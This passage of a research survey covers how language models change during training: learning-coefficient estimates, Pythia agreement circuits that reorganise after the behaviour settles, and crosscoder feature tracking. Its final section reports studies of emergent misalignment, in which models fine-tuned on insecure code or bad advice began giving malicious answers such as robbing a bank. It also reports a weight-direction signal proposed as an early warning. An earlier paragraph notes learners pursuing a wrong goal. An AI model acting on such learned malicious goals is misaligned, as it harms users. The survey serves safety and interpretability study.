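These averages come from 25 networks that differed only in their seeds. Elliott and colleagues chose the setting because it gave the largest share of runs with two transitions. Under some other settings, the network skipped the second phase. This choice makes the three phases look more typical than they are, but it does not by itself explain why the coefficient rose from one phase to the next.

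They draw a lesson for safety from the second phase. If training had stopped there, the mouse would still have headed for the corner, although its designer wanted it to seek the cheese. The calculation from the example with two solutions also shows that a Bayesian learner with limited data can prefer a simple policy with the wrong goal to a more complex policy that earns more reward.

### A Bayesian theory of networks trained another way

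The main objection to this research is that its theorems describe Bayesian learning, while nearly all networks learn by some form of stochastic gradient descent. A Bayesian learner compares every region of weights at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from a random start and may never come near the region the Bayesian learner would choose. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, call Bayesian learning the best understood method for models of this kind and list gradient descent as a different one. Lee and colleagues describe the link between the two as the main gap in the theory, and Elliott and colleagues also leave it open.

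A related problem is that the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and checkpoints from the middle of training are usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues found that a strong enough pull towards the checkpoint gave stable estimates throughout training, but they call this surprising and have no theoretical explanation. One possibility they raise is that the estimate describes a different landscape, in which the current weights are at a minimum.

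The sampler's settings add further uncertainty. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses a pull γ of 0.01, compared with 13.3 in the earlier study. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments. Different networks may need different settings, but a researcher who is free to adjust them could keep the ones that give the most appealing curve.

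Carroll and colleagues reduce this risk by trying a grid of settings and looking for a range in which the estimate no longer depends on the step size. This rule does not use the positions of the stages, but it still requires judgement, and one choice of settings may not suit every checkpoint. When *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) used the same settings for every checkpoint, some chains moved into a different solution and produced negative estimates. The paper also reports estimates with the step size adjusted by hand for each group of solutions.

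Proponents reply that Bayesian learning is an idealisation, which they judge by its predictions. Lee and colleagues describe the method as modelling the optimiser's path with a Bayesian process, deriving predictions about stages, and testing them on networks trained in the usual way. The 2023 toy-model study gives this approach some direct support, since both Bayesian inference and gradient descent moved abruptly between solutions in its small networks. It also proposed that each abrupt transition in ordinary training has a Bayesian counterpart. If so, researchers could use the theory without assuming that the transitions happen at the same time in both processes.

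Proponents support the accuracy of the estimates with tests on linear networks with several layers, where theory gives the true coefficient. Lau and colleagues found that their method recovered it well, but they warn that estimates may be poor where they had not tuned the sampler to the individual network. Estimates for a transformer cannot be checked this way, so Wang and colleagues do not vouch for the exact values, but they expect heads with higher estimates to have higher coefficients.

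This defence is fairly strong when researchers use the coefficient to find places worth investigating, because they can check each one by other means, as with the multigram circuit. The claim that Bayesian theory explains the stages is harder to defend, partly because the standard transition in that theory lowers the loss and raises the coefficient. But the coefficient fell during LM3 in the language model and during LR3 and LR4 in the regression model, and drifted downwards late in the final phase of the mouse experiment. The free energy formula allows a fall when the loss stays the same, since a simpler solution is then better, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full account of these stages is still missing.

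## Agreement circuits in Pythia that change after the behaviour settles

The circuit a language model uses for a task can keep changing long after the model has learned the task. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked the circuit for subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters, and in ten runs of the smaller pythia-410m, nine of them from PolyPythias, a suite of repeated Pythia runs. All eleven models had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, but the neurons and attention heads responsible for it kept changing for tens of thousands of steps.

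### The agreement gap

After "The key to the cabinet" the next word should be "is", and after "The keys to the cabinet" it should be "are". To get both right, a model has to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information past the second noun, and choose the matching verb form. The test sentences follow the same pattern, for example "The guard near the doctors". Yao and colleagues used 400 pairs of sentences to search for circuits and a separate 192 pairs to test them. A model gets a pair right only if it prefers the correct verb in both sentences, so a model that always prefers singular verbs scores zero. At steps 256 and 512, the models almost always preferred singular verbs.

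To measure how strongly a model prefers one verb, they calculate the agreement gap:

G = average of ln [P(verb that fits the first sentence) / P(verb that fits the second)]

For the example, this is the log of P(is)/P(are), which should be positive after "The key to the cabinet" (G₁) and negative after "The keys to the cabinet" (G₂). In the fully trained pythia-1b, the two values were +3.48 and −3.48, so the correct verb was about 32 times as likely as the wrong one, as a geometric average.

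To find out whether a set of components matters for agreement, Yao and colleagues ran the model on the first sentence and overwrote the activity of those components. They used either its average over many sentences (G_avg) or its values from the second sentence (G_swap):

necessity = (G₁ − G_avg) / G₁

sufficiency = (G₁ − G_swap) / (G₁ − G₂)

For the circuit they finally settled on in pythia-1b, the gap was +0.76 with averaged activity and −2.29 with swapped activity. This gives

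necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

After the swap, the input is still "The key to the cabinet", but the model gives "are" about ten times the probability of "is". A sufficiency of 100% would mean that swapping the components had the same effect as replacing "key" with "keys". The rest of the model stays intact, so a high score does not mean that the components could handle agreement alone.

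### Accuracy by step 2,000

At step 2,000, median accuracy across the ten pythia-410m runs was 96.9%, and the worst run scored 88.5%. At the end of training, the median was 91.7%. The median agreement gap barely changed, from 3.35 to 3.39. In pythia-1b, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8% while the gap grew from 3.21 to 3.48.

The behaviour is therefore mostly stable, but accuracy falls slightly, which Yao and colleagues call "somewhat mysterious". The errors at the final checkpoint occur when the second noun differs in number from the subject, as in "The key to the cabinets". The researchers suggest that the models may be making the verb agree with the nearer noun, but they do not test whether the later changes in the circuit caused these errors.

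### Fewer neurons at the subject

Yao and colleagues first looked at the MLP neurons active at the subject noun. They ranked the neurons with relevance patching, which estimates a neuron's effect by multiplying its activity by a modified gradient of the agreement gap. They then counted how many of the top-ranked neurons it took to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency.

| Run | Step 2,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
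|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-1b | 555 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| pythia-410m, seed 1 | 462 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| pythia-410m, seed 9 | 472 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| pythia-410m, seed 3 | 491 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| pythia-410m, seed 4 | 446 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

Across the ten smaller models, the median count fell from about 470 at step 2,000 to about 20 at step 18,000, and was still about 20 at the end of training. The counts are estimates, because Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. The decline is far too large to be explained by interpolation error, but a rise from 21 to 41 may not be meaningful.

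The surviving neurons mostly came from the earlier, larger sets. In pythia-1b, all 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of those 21 were still in the final set. Training seems to have concentrated the task in a few of the neurons that already performed it.

The count could also fall if the ranking method worked better on later checkpoints, since researchers have to include more neurons when the ranking is poor. To check this, Yao and colleagues changed how the method assigns credit between layers. With either version, the 16 top-ranked neurons provided less than a fifth of the available improvement at step 2,000 and more than half at the end. The choice of threshold matters more. At 70% instead of 50%, the count for pythia-1b rose again at the final checkpoint, probably because by then the model also relied on neurons at the position where it predicts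 the verb.

### A different head carries the number

Information about the subject has to reach the position where the model predicts the verb, and only attention heads can move it there. Yao and colleagues tested every head at that position. For each head, the table gives the smaller of its necessity and sufficiency in pythia-1b. L15H7 is head 7 in layer 15, counting both from zero.

| Step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
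|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The two heads in layer 15 gradually lost influence to L13H7, which had the most influence by step 18,000. The neurons' connections to these heads changed at the same time. To see which head a neuron's information passed through, Yao and colleagues swapped the neuron's activity, then repeated the swap while holding one head at its original value. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the neurons acted mainly through L15H7. Later, many acted through both heads, and by the end most acted through L13H7.

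None of the eleven models had the same three leading heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000. However, the third head often contributes little (7% in pythia-1b at step 2,000), so the leading head is a better guide to turnover. It changed in pythia-1b and in six of the ten smaller models, but stayed the same in the other four. In seed 1, for example, the same head scored 90% at step 2,000 and 81% at the end.

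### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the finished pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues built a small circuit by hand. It has three parts:

1. Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words.
2. L13H7 carries the number of the subject to the position before the verb.
3. Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the probabilities of the verb forms. Three favour the correct form, and five work against it.

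The last five are part of the circuit even though they make the model worse at agreement. Replacing their activity with its average widened the agreement gap by about 25%.

Yao and colleagues made several judgement calls in building this circuit. They kept only one head, although L15H2 and some neurons at the preposition also carry the number. They left out the first MLP layer because averaging its output at the subject did so much general damage that the test was hard to interpret. Most of the candidate neurons came from relevance patching, but they added a few found with a different method. They then removed three of the 21 candidates, one at a time, because the circuit worked almost as well without them. They do not claim that the circuit is complete or as small as possible.

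Much of the 78% necessity and 83% sufficiency also comes from the head. L13H7 alone reached 67% and 68%, so the 18 neurons added 11 and 15 percentage points. This was most of the gain available from neurons, since all those in the layers and positions under consideration, about 6,000 times as many, reached only 83% and 88% together with the same head.

The circuit also worked on sentences that were not used to select it. Its sufficiency was 82% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia and between 78% and 89% on three other sentence patterns. Sufficiency fell to 42% when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons in the last two layers work only when the verb directly follows a noun, which would make the circuit narrower than "subject-verb agreement" implies.

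### Loss spikes in two of the runs

Seeds 3 and 4 of pythia-410m were already known as outliers, because their loss had spiked during training and they did worse than the other seeds on benchmarks. In both runs, the number of neurons needed for agreement rose sharply when the loss spiked, at about step 83,000 for seed 3 and step 123,000 for seed 4.

Seed 3 could still handle agreement throughout the spike, and the number of neurons then fell again. But its final set of 30 neurons contained none of the 12 from step 50,000. Seed 4 lost much of the ability and then relearned it. It finished with 255 neurons, only one of which was among the 35 from step 50,000.

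Yao and colleagues interpret these runs as a sign that training generally shrinks a model's circuit once it has learned agreement. Only seed 3 supports this directly, since seed 4's training ended before its circuit could shrink again. The two runs are better evidence that the same network can do the same task with almost entirely different neurons. In ordinary runs, the later neurons are largely a subset of the earlier ones, which could have suggested that those neurons were indispensable.

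### Stable algorithms in other Pythia circuits

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at each of 154 checkpoints. Their four tasks were agreement, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a year so that a war ends after it began, and naming the person mentioned only once in the task with Mary, John and the drink.

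They treated each attention head and each MLP layer as a unit. For each checkpoint, they estimated the importance of every connection between units and looked for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Most models learned a given task after a similar amount of text, whatever their size. The heads known to matter for the task appeared at about the same time as the model learned it, though this part of the evidence is correlational.

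In the 160-million-parameter model, some of those heads later stopped performing their roles, though the model continued to perform well on the tasks throughout. One head began to copy the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head responded to an item in a sequence by promoting the next one. It lost this behaviour near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer was gaining it.

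Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They tested this only for the Mary and John task, where the finished circuit works in three steps. Some heads detect that John has appeared twice, others steer attention away from John, and a last group copies Mary or lowers the probability of John. For each step, they calculated

score = effect of the heads assigned to the step / effect of all heads that could contribute to it

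The scores stayed fairly level, generally above 50%, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. If unknown heads had taken over a step, its score would have dropped. The test covered only checkpoints at which every type of head in the circuit had already appeared, so it shows stability after the circuit formed but doesn't show what happened earlier.

The agreement results fit this account. In pythia-1b, the function stayed nearly constant from step 2,000 onwards. The algorithm also stayed broadly the same, with neurons at the subject detecting its grammatical number and a head moving that information to the verb. The components that carried out these steps changed a great deal, especially the head.

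How stable the algorithm looks depends on how finely one describes it. L15H7 and L15H2, the two heads from early in training, read the number almost entirely from the subject. By the end of training, L13H7 also read it from the preposition, so part of the information took an extra step. L13H7 also passes its output to neurons in the last two layers, while L15H7 and L15H2 are in the last layer and have little or no processing after them. A researcher who counted these extra steps as part of the algorithm would say that it had changed.

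The two studies' findings on circuit size seem to conflict. Yao and colleagues usually saw circuits shrink, whereas Tigges and colleagues found that some stayed the same size and others fluctuated, with no clear pattern. The difference in units could explain this. If a layer has 50 relevant neurons early in training and two at the end, a search that treats the layer as a single unit includes the layer both times.

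Differences in method make a direct comparison even less reliable. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared relevance patching with the method that Tigges and colleagues used, on six tasks and five models. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared only 23% of their combined components when the units were heads and MLP layers, and 16% when they were neurons. The circuits that Tigges and colleagues' method found for two different tasks overlapped more, by an average of 56% for heads and layers. Removing one task's circuit of heads and layers also hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on its own. A circuit of heads and layers may therefore look stable during training partly because it consists of layers that the model uses for almost everything.

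Components can also keep their roles even when the training text changes. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that five induction heads kept their role, and no others joined them, when training continued for 8,000 steps on a different but similar collection of text.

### Dating the formation of a circuit

These results make it harder to say that a circuit "forms at" a certain stage. L13H7 became the leading agreement head in pythia-1b between steps 8,000 and 18,000, but the model had already handled agreement for at least 6,000 steps by then, using other heads. A researcher who found L13H7 in the finished model and traced it backwards might date the agreement circuit to the later period. If the loss or some other measure happened to change in the same period, the researcher might also wrongly conclude that the model was learning agreement at that stage.

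In pythia-1b, heads that carry the subject's number were in place by step 2,000, and L13H7 had become the leading head by step 18,000. These are different events, so a claim about formation is safer when it specifies what formed.

Even the function may develop one part at a time. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied the Mary and John task in the period that the algorithm test left out. Early in training, Pythia models do worse than chance on the task because they tend to choose John, the repeated name. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy in choosing between the two names dropped to 32% at step 2,000, while its loss on ordinary text kept falling.

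A set of heads was already copying the repeated name to the output. Replacing these heads' outputs with an average from other sentences shifted the model's preference towards the correct name. The head that most strongly counteracts the repeated name in the finished model was almost inactive at this point. It gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John", compared with 85% a thousand steps later and 93% at the end of training.

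Dahiya and Blondin then copied the finished head's weights into the model at step 2,000 and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose to 69%, and the preference for the correct name moved 35% of the way to its final strength. In the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, the same operation moved the preference 68% and 41% of the way, respectively.

The suppressing head was chosen from the finished model, so its early inactivity does not rule out that some other head was doing a little suppression then. The transplant is better evidence, since it shows that what this head later learned was enough to reverse many of the early errors. The early model therefore had one part of the finished circuit without the part that limits it, rather than a weak version of the whole circuit.

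Nobody yet knows why the agreement circuit reorganises. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early circuit forms partly by chance, from features that happen to be useful, then serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one. In grokking, too, a network replaces one working solution with another. To test the scaffold idea, researchers would have to interfere with L15H7 and L15H2 during early training, much as Chen and colleagues did with BERT's syntax heads, and see whether L13H7 still took over. If it took over sooner, or just as easily, that would suggest the early heads compete with L13H7 more than they help it develop.

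## Features followed from checkpoint to checkpoint

Attention heads keep the same number throughout training, so Yao and colleagues could look up L13H7 at any checkpoint. But researchers find features by fitting a dictionary (a long list of directions) to the model's activations. If they fit a new dictionary at each checkpoint, feature 12 in one may be unrelated to feature 12 in the next.

Matching the two lists of features afterwards is error-prone, according to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), because dictionaries trained with different seeds contain partly different features. Barez and colleagues also list duplicated and split features among the known problems. A concept may therefore seem to appear, vanish or split between two checkpoints when only the dictionary has changed.

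### One dictionary for many checkpoints

The usual way to fit a dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation vector x from a few directions:

1. The encoder computes an activation for every feature, f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative values to zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results, x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.
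3. Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i |w_i|, where w_i is the decoder vector of feature i. The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises the use of many features at once.

A crosscoder does the same for several checkpoints together. Researchers run all of them on the same text and combine their activations:

f = σ(Σ_c W_enc^c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec^c f + b_dec^c

Here c is the checkpoint and σ is ReLU or a similar function. Each token has one set of feature activations shared by all checkpoints, but each feature has a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. The length of that vector, the decoder norm, serves as the feature's strength at that checkpoint. For example, if a feature has an activation of 2 on "dogs" and decoder norms of 0, 0.5 and 1.5 at three checkpoints, it adds vectors of length 0, 1 and 3 to the three reconstructions. A plot of the norms shows the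 feature growing.

A feature's decoder vectors can also point in different directions at different checkpoints. It therefore counts as the same feature if it responds to the same tokens, even if the model represents it along another direction.

### A chain of autoencoders

An earlier method, SAE-Track, keeps a separate dictionary for each checkpoint but links them. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, started each autoencoder from the finished one for the previous checkpoint. The later autoencoders needed less than a twentieth of the usual training steps, and each feature kept its number from one checkpoint to the next. The main experiments used layer 4 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

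Xu and colleagues sampled 256 features and read the texts that activated each one most strongly. Some features responded to the same token throughout training. Others changed meaning, or began as noise and gradually came to respond to a token or a concept. Features for single tokens existed from the start, and features for broader concepts formed later.

To justify the method, Xu and colleagues prove that a single update changes the activations only slightly if the learning rate is small enough. But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart, so the changes can add up. When a numbered feature changes meaning, the model may have reorganised, or the next autoencoder may have reused the number for something else. Xu and colleagues also report that their autoencoders behave like conventionally trained ones and that the method does not create the convergence they observe. These checks support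 the general trends more than they support the claim that any one numbered feature stays the same between checkpoints.

Their progress measure avoids much of this problem. For each feature, they took the 25 tokens that activated it most at the end of training, then followed the model's own activations for those tokens back through the checkpoints:

progress = average similarity among the 25 activations − average similarity among random activations

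This measure rose gradually for most features. It depends on hindsight, since the tokens come from the final checkpoint, but it requires no matching between dictionaries. Xu and colleagues also found that features kept changing direction after their meaning had settled. They could not use decoder norms to track feature strength because they fixed every decoder vector at length one.

### A turning point near step 1,000

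Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. They studied a middle layer in each of two models, using up to 98,304 features for the 160-million-parameter model and 32,768 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random starting weights, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others began to form mainly around step 1,000, and most of these lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Most features also changed direction so sharply around step 1,000 that their earlier and later directions were nearly perpendicular.

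Ge and colleagues propose that training has an early statistical phase, in which the model learns how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur, followed by a feature-learning phase. The best evidence for the first phase is that the model's predictions quickly approached the frequencies of single tokens and pairs, and its loss came close to the minimum achievable from those frequencies alone. This evidence doesn't involve a crosscoder. Hoogland and colleagues saw the same change in the first stage of their small language model.

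For the second phase, Ge and colleagues estimate how much of the available space each feature has to itself:

D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length one. A feature perpendicular to all others scores 1, and two equally strong features on the same line score ½ each. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the 768 dimensions in the smaller model. They interpret this as the old features being squeezed together to make room for new ones.

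The two patterns also appeared with two other seeds, a GPT-2 model, a different text collection and half as many checkpoints. Step 1,000 is only an approximate date, because the neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports an earlier peak in feature formation. In Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, the number of new features per step fell about fortyfold during the first 1,000 steps and about tenfold over the rest of training. Among the features the paper calls persistent carriers, about 40% in the smaller model and 31% in the larger were already weakly active at step 0. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring new features per step. Ten features that appear between steps 1 and 2 give a rate of 10 per step, while ten that appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000 give a rate of 0.01.

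More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation in a sample of 100 was only 0.31, so timing explains about a tenth of the variation in complexity. In the larger model, previous-token features arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000 and most induction features between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Yet Pythia 1B could already perform induction after about 6 billion tokens, or roughly step 3,000. The later induction features may be refinements, or they may have had predecessors with different feature numbers.

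### What a rising decoder norm shows

Ge and colleagues argue that the decoder norm directly reflects a feature's strength. If a feature is missing at a checkpoint, a long decoder vector for that checkpoint would add error and raise the penalty, so training shortens the vector.

The feature activations combine information from all the checkpoints. A feature may respond to "dogs" because the final model detects plural subjects, even if the early model does not. The early decoder norm can still be above zero if the early model happens to give "dogs" and "cats" similar vectors. A rising norm means that the model's activations increasingly shift in a consistent direction on the tokens where the feature is active.

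Ge and colleagues tested the norms by training a linear classifier at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The classifier's error fell as the norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87 across the features of a small crosscoder, which confirms that the norm tracks how easily the information can be read from the activations. But the classifier's training labels came from the crosscoder itself, so the test can't show that the feature is a real unit of the early model or that later layers use it.

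Other work suggests a large difference between what a model's activations contain and what the model uses. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) broke activations into components at many checkpoints of seven models and put partial reconstructions back into the models. Preserving the models' output took substantially fewer components than reconstructing the activations. Because a crosscoder learns to reconstruct activations, a high norm may partly reflect activity that has little effect on the output.

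*Learning to Read Out* tracks the unembedding, the weights that turn the final activations into scores for the next token. The norm is more directly linked to behaviour here because, for a given activation, it determines how far a feature moves the scores of its tokens. Even here, only the shape of the curve is meaningful, because multiplying all of a feature's norms by ten and dividing its activations by ten leaves the fit unchanged. A higher curve therefore does not mean a more important feature.

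### False births and hidden ones

The sparsity penalty can make a feature seem to begin later than it did. It pushes a decoder vector towards zero where the feature is inactive or not shared, as *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) explains, but it also shrinks weak features that are really there. Suppose that a feature's true contribution at one checkpoint has length s, and no other feature overlaps with it. With the penalty given above, the crosscoder chooses the length u that minimises

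(s − u)² + λu

The solution is u = s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, true lengths of 0.4, 0.6 and 2 become 0, 0.1 and 1.5. The feature seems to appear between the first two checkpoints, although it was already present at the first. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for strong activations, which shrinks them less but does little for weak ones.

Ge and colleagues' crosscoder also sets a feature's contribution to zero at any checkpoint where its activation times its decoder norm falls below a threshold. As a side effect, inactive features keep small positive norms. They therefore count a feature as present at a checkpoint only when its norm there exceeds 0.3, and a different cutoff would change when features are counted as first appearing.

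A crosscoder can also split one continuous development into several features. Ge and colleagues found three features, numbered 66688, 53542 and 42307, that all respond to long passages with repeated text and contribute to induction. Each appears and disappears abruptly, in a separate period of training. They tested dictionaries of 6,144 to 98,304 features, and larger dictionaries produced more of these successive features, although almost exactly one was active at any checkpoint after step 2,000. A plot of feature 53542 alone would show induction-related activity appearing suddenly and then vanishing.

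Ge and colleagues say that such splitting is rare and mainly affects features that are active often. They suggest that the model refines which inputs activate the feature, until the later version fits better as a separate dictionary entry. The change in the model may then be real but gradual. Researchers can look for splits by fitting dictionaries of several sizes and searching for features with similar decoder directions.

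Preprocessing can affect the curves too. Ge and colleagues scale the activations from every checkpoint to the same average size. In GPT-2, the vectors that encode word position are very large early in training, so this scaling shrinks everything else. As a result, features present from the start seem to peak later.

### When a feature starts to matter

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured a feature's effect on behaviour instead of its strength. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models of about one billion parameters. They chose checkpoints where the pattern of activations or accuracy on subject-verb agreement changed markedly. For Pythia, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64, 500, 2,000 and 143,000.

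A feature's indirect effect (IE) is how much its removal raises

m = log P(wrong verb) − log P(correct verb)

They estimated this from gradients for all features at once, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE(c) = |IE(c)| / Σ |IE at each checkpoint|

These are some of the shares in the Pythia triplet:

| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
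|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| Singular "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model moves from detectors for particular words and endings to more general grammatical ones. This shift continued after accuracy levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, much as the agreement heads kept changing. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, shared detectors replaced some that were specific to one language, though the model kept more separate features for Hindi.

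The same detectors appear under different numbers in different crosscoders, so their shares can be roughly checked. If we count only the checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, the later one accounts for 37% of the "-ans" feature's effect in the crosscoder for that pair and 38% in the triplet crosscoder. For the "woman" feature, the shares are 28% and 15%. The choice of checkpoints can therefore noticeably change a feature's apparent history.

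RelIE can also exaggerate the birth of a feature, because Bayazit and colleagues set average effects below 0.1 to zero. A feature with an effect of 0.09 at one checkpoint and 0.11 at the next would get a share of 100% at the second instead of 55%. The shares ignore signs, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same share at both.

The dictionary misses some of the model's activity. Replacing the layer's output with the triplet crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss at the final Pythia checkpoint by 0.54 nats, which means the model gave the correct token about 42% less probability, as a geometric average. The paper's stated limitations include the choice of checkpoints, subjective labels and the fact that gradient estimates do not guarantee a causal effect.

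### Removing features at the checkpoint in question

To test the gradient estimates, Bayazit and colleagues removed the top ten features one at a time at both checkpoints of each pair. The ratio of the two effects had an average rank correlation with RelIE of 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo. Its correlation with a similar share based on decoder norms was lower, at 0.787 and 0.843. In one Pythia comparison, between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the correlation was only 0.316 for decoder norms, against 0.934 for RelIE.

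RelIE has an advantage in this test because it estimates the same effect that the removals measure. The removals still tie individual features to agreement at specific checkpoints, and the weaker result for decoder norms confirms that a feature can be strong without mattering for the task.

Ge and colleagues ranked features in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model by their estimated effect on a task, averaged over all checkpoints, then removed the top features or kept only those. For agreement, a few dozen features were enough to disrupt or restore performance across the checkpoints, and random features had much less effect. For the Mary and John task, removing the top features seriously damaged performance, but keeping only those did not restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the task needs more interacting features than the ranking identified.

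Three agreement features each had the largest estimated effect at different checkpoints. Two of them, 50159 and 69636, mark the end of the phrase between the subject and the verb, and 69636 does so more accurately. Ge and colleagues interpret the sequence as a circuit evolving as its components replace one another. But 50159 and 69636 could also be one improving feature that the crosscoder split in two. If a smaller dictionary showed a single feature in their place, that would favour this explanation.

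## A direction that rotates as fine-tuning makes a model misaligned

The circuits and features described so far formed while models trained on general text. Developers usually then fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which can change its behaviour in ways they did not intend. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples began to misbehave on unrelated questions, a phenomenon they called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) linked this change to a sudden rotation of a single learned vector. If such a rotation reliably came before the harmful answers, developers could use it as a warning to stop the training run.

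### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a control in which the requests explained that the code was for teaching. Training on the same answers then did not make the model misaligned, so the flawed code cannot be the whole cause.

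Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on incorrect car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Giordani thinks this kind of fine-tuning wears away earlier alignment training instead of teaching new behaviour. On a sample harmful answer, the misaligned model's probabilities closely resembled those of the model before any alignment training. But Wang and colleagues saw about as much misalignment when they started from a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so losing refusal training can't be the full explanation.

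### An adapter made of two vectors

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, which makes the internal change hard to follow. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

B and A are thin matrices, r is the rank, and α is a fixed scaling factor. At rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so for an input x the adapter adds

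α (a · x) b

to the layer's output. The vector a determines how strongly each input triggers the adapter, and b is the direction it adds. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers, while a rank-one adapter has 10,000.

According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and with as little as a single rank-one adapter on one weight matrix. In models of 14 billion parameters, up to 40% of answers were misaligned while 99% remained coherent. The single-adapter setup is convenient for studying training because two vectors contain everything the model learned in fine-tuning.

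### Measuring the turn

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe how Turner and colleagues looked for the turn. Let v_t be one of the adapter's vectors at step t. The measure compares the way back to an earlier step with the way forward to a later one:

turn at t = cos(v_(t−5) − v_t, v_(t+5) − v_t)

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and the score is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. Random jitter also gives a score near 0, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. Rao and colleagues therefore ignored steps where the vector had barely moved.

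Turner and colleagues found that the direction turned sharply within a narrow window of steps, along with a peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights. Neither of these internal measurements shows when the model's answers change. Arnold and Lörch (2025) used order parameters to study that timing. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this term means one number whose value is low on one side of a transition and high on the other. Such a number gives better evidence if it is not itself the thing researchers are trying to explain. In the grokking study, for example, the progress measures were separate from test loss.

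Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changed well after the gradient norm peaked, according to a summary in Truong's mostly theoretical paper, *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026). Because of this gap, the peak could serve as an early warning, but a researcher who used it to date the misalignment would date it too early.

### Why the size of the adapter matters

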